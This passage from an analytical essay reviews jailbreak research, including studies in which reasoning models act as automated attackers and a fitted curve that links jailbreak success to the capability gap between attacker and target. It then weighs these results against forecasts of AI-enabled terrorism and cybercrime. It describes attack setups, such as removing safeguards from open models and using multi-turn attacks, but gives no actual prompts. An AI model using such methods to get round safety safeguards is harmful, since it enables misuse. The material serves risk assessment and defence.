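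As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker on a random subset of requests. Only four of 900 replies got the highest score. They conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but they tried only one model without it. They also describe an "alignment regression", in which more capable generations of models undermine the safeguards of earlier ones. The experiment supports the claim that capable models can be effective attackers, but it didn't compare successive generations of attackers, so it doesn't measure a trend.

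The study also doesn't quite show that anyone can do this. The attacking models apparently failed when given only a brief order to jailbreak, and the detailed instructions that worked are not public. Three language models scored the replies, and their average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 100. But Hagendorff and colleagues checked the accuracy of only some answers, so a maximum score doesn't guarantee that the help would work.

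In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreak success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models so the models would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings across 29 targets. Each pairing used up to four attack methods, one of them multi-turn, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 tries each. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

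The gap is the difference between the two models' scores on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The median curve across targets, leaving out a few early Llama models that it fitted poorly, is then

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73δ − 0.79)).

An attacker as strong as its target has a δ of zero and a predicted success rate of 31%. Success rates rise with the attacker's strength and fall with the target's. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

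Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how a human attacker would do against future models. They assumed that this person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Their formula gives these predictions:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate for the human |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 96% | 7% |
| 98.5% | 1.4% |

It would be a mistake to take the last two rows at face value.

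The two differ by 2.5 points on the test, yet the predicted success rate falls by a factor of five, so a few errors in the test's answer key could affect the prediction more than real differences between models. The strongest attacking model in the study scored only about 62%, so nobody has checked the curve for an attacker at 89.8%. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that people apply what they learn from one request to the next, which their automated attacks didn't do.

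A human attacker can also use an AI model, so the attacker's capability won't stay fixed. Suppose the best closed and open-weight models both improve by one logit a year, and the open ones are six months behind. An open-weight attacker then has a δ of −0.5 against the newest closed model, and the formula gives a success rate of 16% every year. Each closed model would resist a fixed attacker better than its predecessor did, but the newest attacker would succeed as often as before. Against a closed model released a year earlier and still on sale, the rate would be 52%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

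### Whether the curve applies to models with filters

The formula has no separate term for external filters. If a filter blocks a fixed share f of harmful replies, the success rate against the whole product is

product rate = R(δ) × (1 − f),

where R(δ) is the rate from the fitted curve. With f at 90%, even an attacker far ahead of the model would succeed only 10% of the time, while the original curve approaches 100%. But f probably isn't fixed either, since an attacker less capable than the target may still outwit a weaker filter. Predicting the result would require the attacker's gap to each of them.

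Comparing domains within one product tests the curve directly. The attacker and target don't change between domains, so δ is the same and the curve predicts the same success rate in each. But none of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro covered biology, the one domain where the model's interface blocked most requests. The UK institute also needed 30 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological misuse as for other harms. Success would vary somewhat by topic even without filters, but a single capability gap can't explain differences this large.

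A curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did closely match the success rates on some closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which they had left out of the fitting. That is good evidence that the curve can carry over to new models, but the OpenAI models in that test came out before the company introduced its layered protections in July 2025.

Capability also explained far more of the variation in robustness here than in the UK institute's data. Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between a target's capability and its vulnerability, after excluding four early Llama models, compared with 0.097 in the institute's data on human attacks on agents. One reason may be that Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak models, and a wide range of capability makes a relationship easier to see. They also gave every target the same safety instructions,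 which would remove some of the differences between developers. The institute's comparison is closer to what an attacker faces when choosing among today's leading products. For those products, extrapolating the curve could easily give the wrong ranking as well as the wrong success rates.

### Published forecasts

Panfilov and colleagues base their forecast directly on jailbreak data, but they predict success rates rather than harm. Forecasts of harm tend to start from capabilities, the people who might misuse them, or expert judgement.

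*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack, using cyber, biological or chemical means, may occur. Co-author Stephen Casper, interviewed in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the model involved to be either open-weight or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

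Jailbreak tests can help make that expectation precise by identifying, before any attack happens, which closed models are poorly safeguarded. An attack that relied on a new jailbreak of one of the best-defended models would be evidence against the expectation. A falling average success rate would be little reason to revise it, because it also depends on the weakest available models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a 16% chance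 by 2031, but this is only approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

These probabilities cover more than misuse. Respondents most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, while deliberate weaponisation by people was less prominent. The damage threshold is also a hundred times Casper's. The institute's published findings don't mention jailbreak data, and even a perfect jailbreak measure would be relevant to only some of the events the probabilities cover.

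Experts in the same survey also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Their median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents expected deception through deepfakes and personalised messages to be a main cause. Much of this deception needs no jailbreak, because a request to write a convincing message from a bank can look like ordinary office work. Lower jailbreak success rates might therefore do little to reduce these losses.

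Other forecasts are less specific. *AI and Biological Risk*, an older forecast based on capability thresholds, predicted that AI would be able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons by late 2025. Such a threshold describes what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, so a jailbreak rate would be a natural input to add. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that more frequent smaller wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly by raising the share of attacks that succeed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

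Forecasters could use jailbreak data without knowing every step between a jailbreak and the resulting harm. A panel could estimate losses from misuse under two conditions, for example that experts need either one hour or 100 hours to jailbreak the easiest model to break above a stated level of capability. The difference between the two estimates would show how much the panel thinks safeguards matter.

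### Whether higher attack costs buy useful time

One reading of the evidence is that safeguards delay misuse. The best-defended models now take experts hours to break, at least in biology and hacking, and FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of breaking a model differ widely between developers. Most people who might misuse a model are not experts and will give up, and those who persist risk a ban. Since the most capable models often have the strongest safeguards, a dangerous new ability may stay out of most attackers' reach until open-weight models have it too. If open-weight models take six months to match a new model, and software companies can fix the flaws it finds within three, the temporary delay would permanently prevent some attacks.

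This reading holds only if defenders use the delay. Six months may be enough to fix popular software, but not to replace old hospital systems or change how companies screen DNA orders. The reading also assumes that no working jailbreak leaks and that every frontier developer has good safeguards, since a single capable, poorly defended model ends the delay for everyone.

The opposing reading is that models are becoming dangerous faster than they are becoming hard to jailbreak. If a developer cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% while a successful jailbreak becomes 20 times as useful to a criminal, the expected harm doubles. The UK institute estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, which is an eightfold increase in two years. If harm grew in proportion, attackers' chance of success would have to fall by seven eighths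 in that time to keep expected harm constant. With open-weight models, the chance of success can hardly fall at all, so their potential for misuse grows with their capability.

This reading is weakest in assuming that harm grows in proportion to capability. A model that completes tasks eight times as long doesn't necessarily do eight times the damage, particularly when defenders use similar models to find flaws first. For many attacks, the main constraint may be materials or people willing to carry them out, rather than information. An ability can also matter little until it crosses a threshold and then matter a great deal, in which case neither proportional growth nor a steady decline in success rates would be a good guide to future harm.

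Both readings can be true, because safeguards can delay each new capability by several months while the total danger continues to rise as more capable models arrive. The case for useful delay looks strongest in biology, where the leading developers have concentrated their defences and an attacker still needs laboratory skill after getting an answer. The case for growing danger is stronger in hacking, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself, its abilities have been improving quickly, and experts still get past the safeguards.
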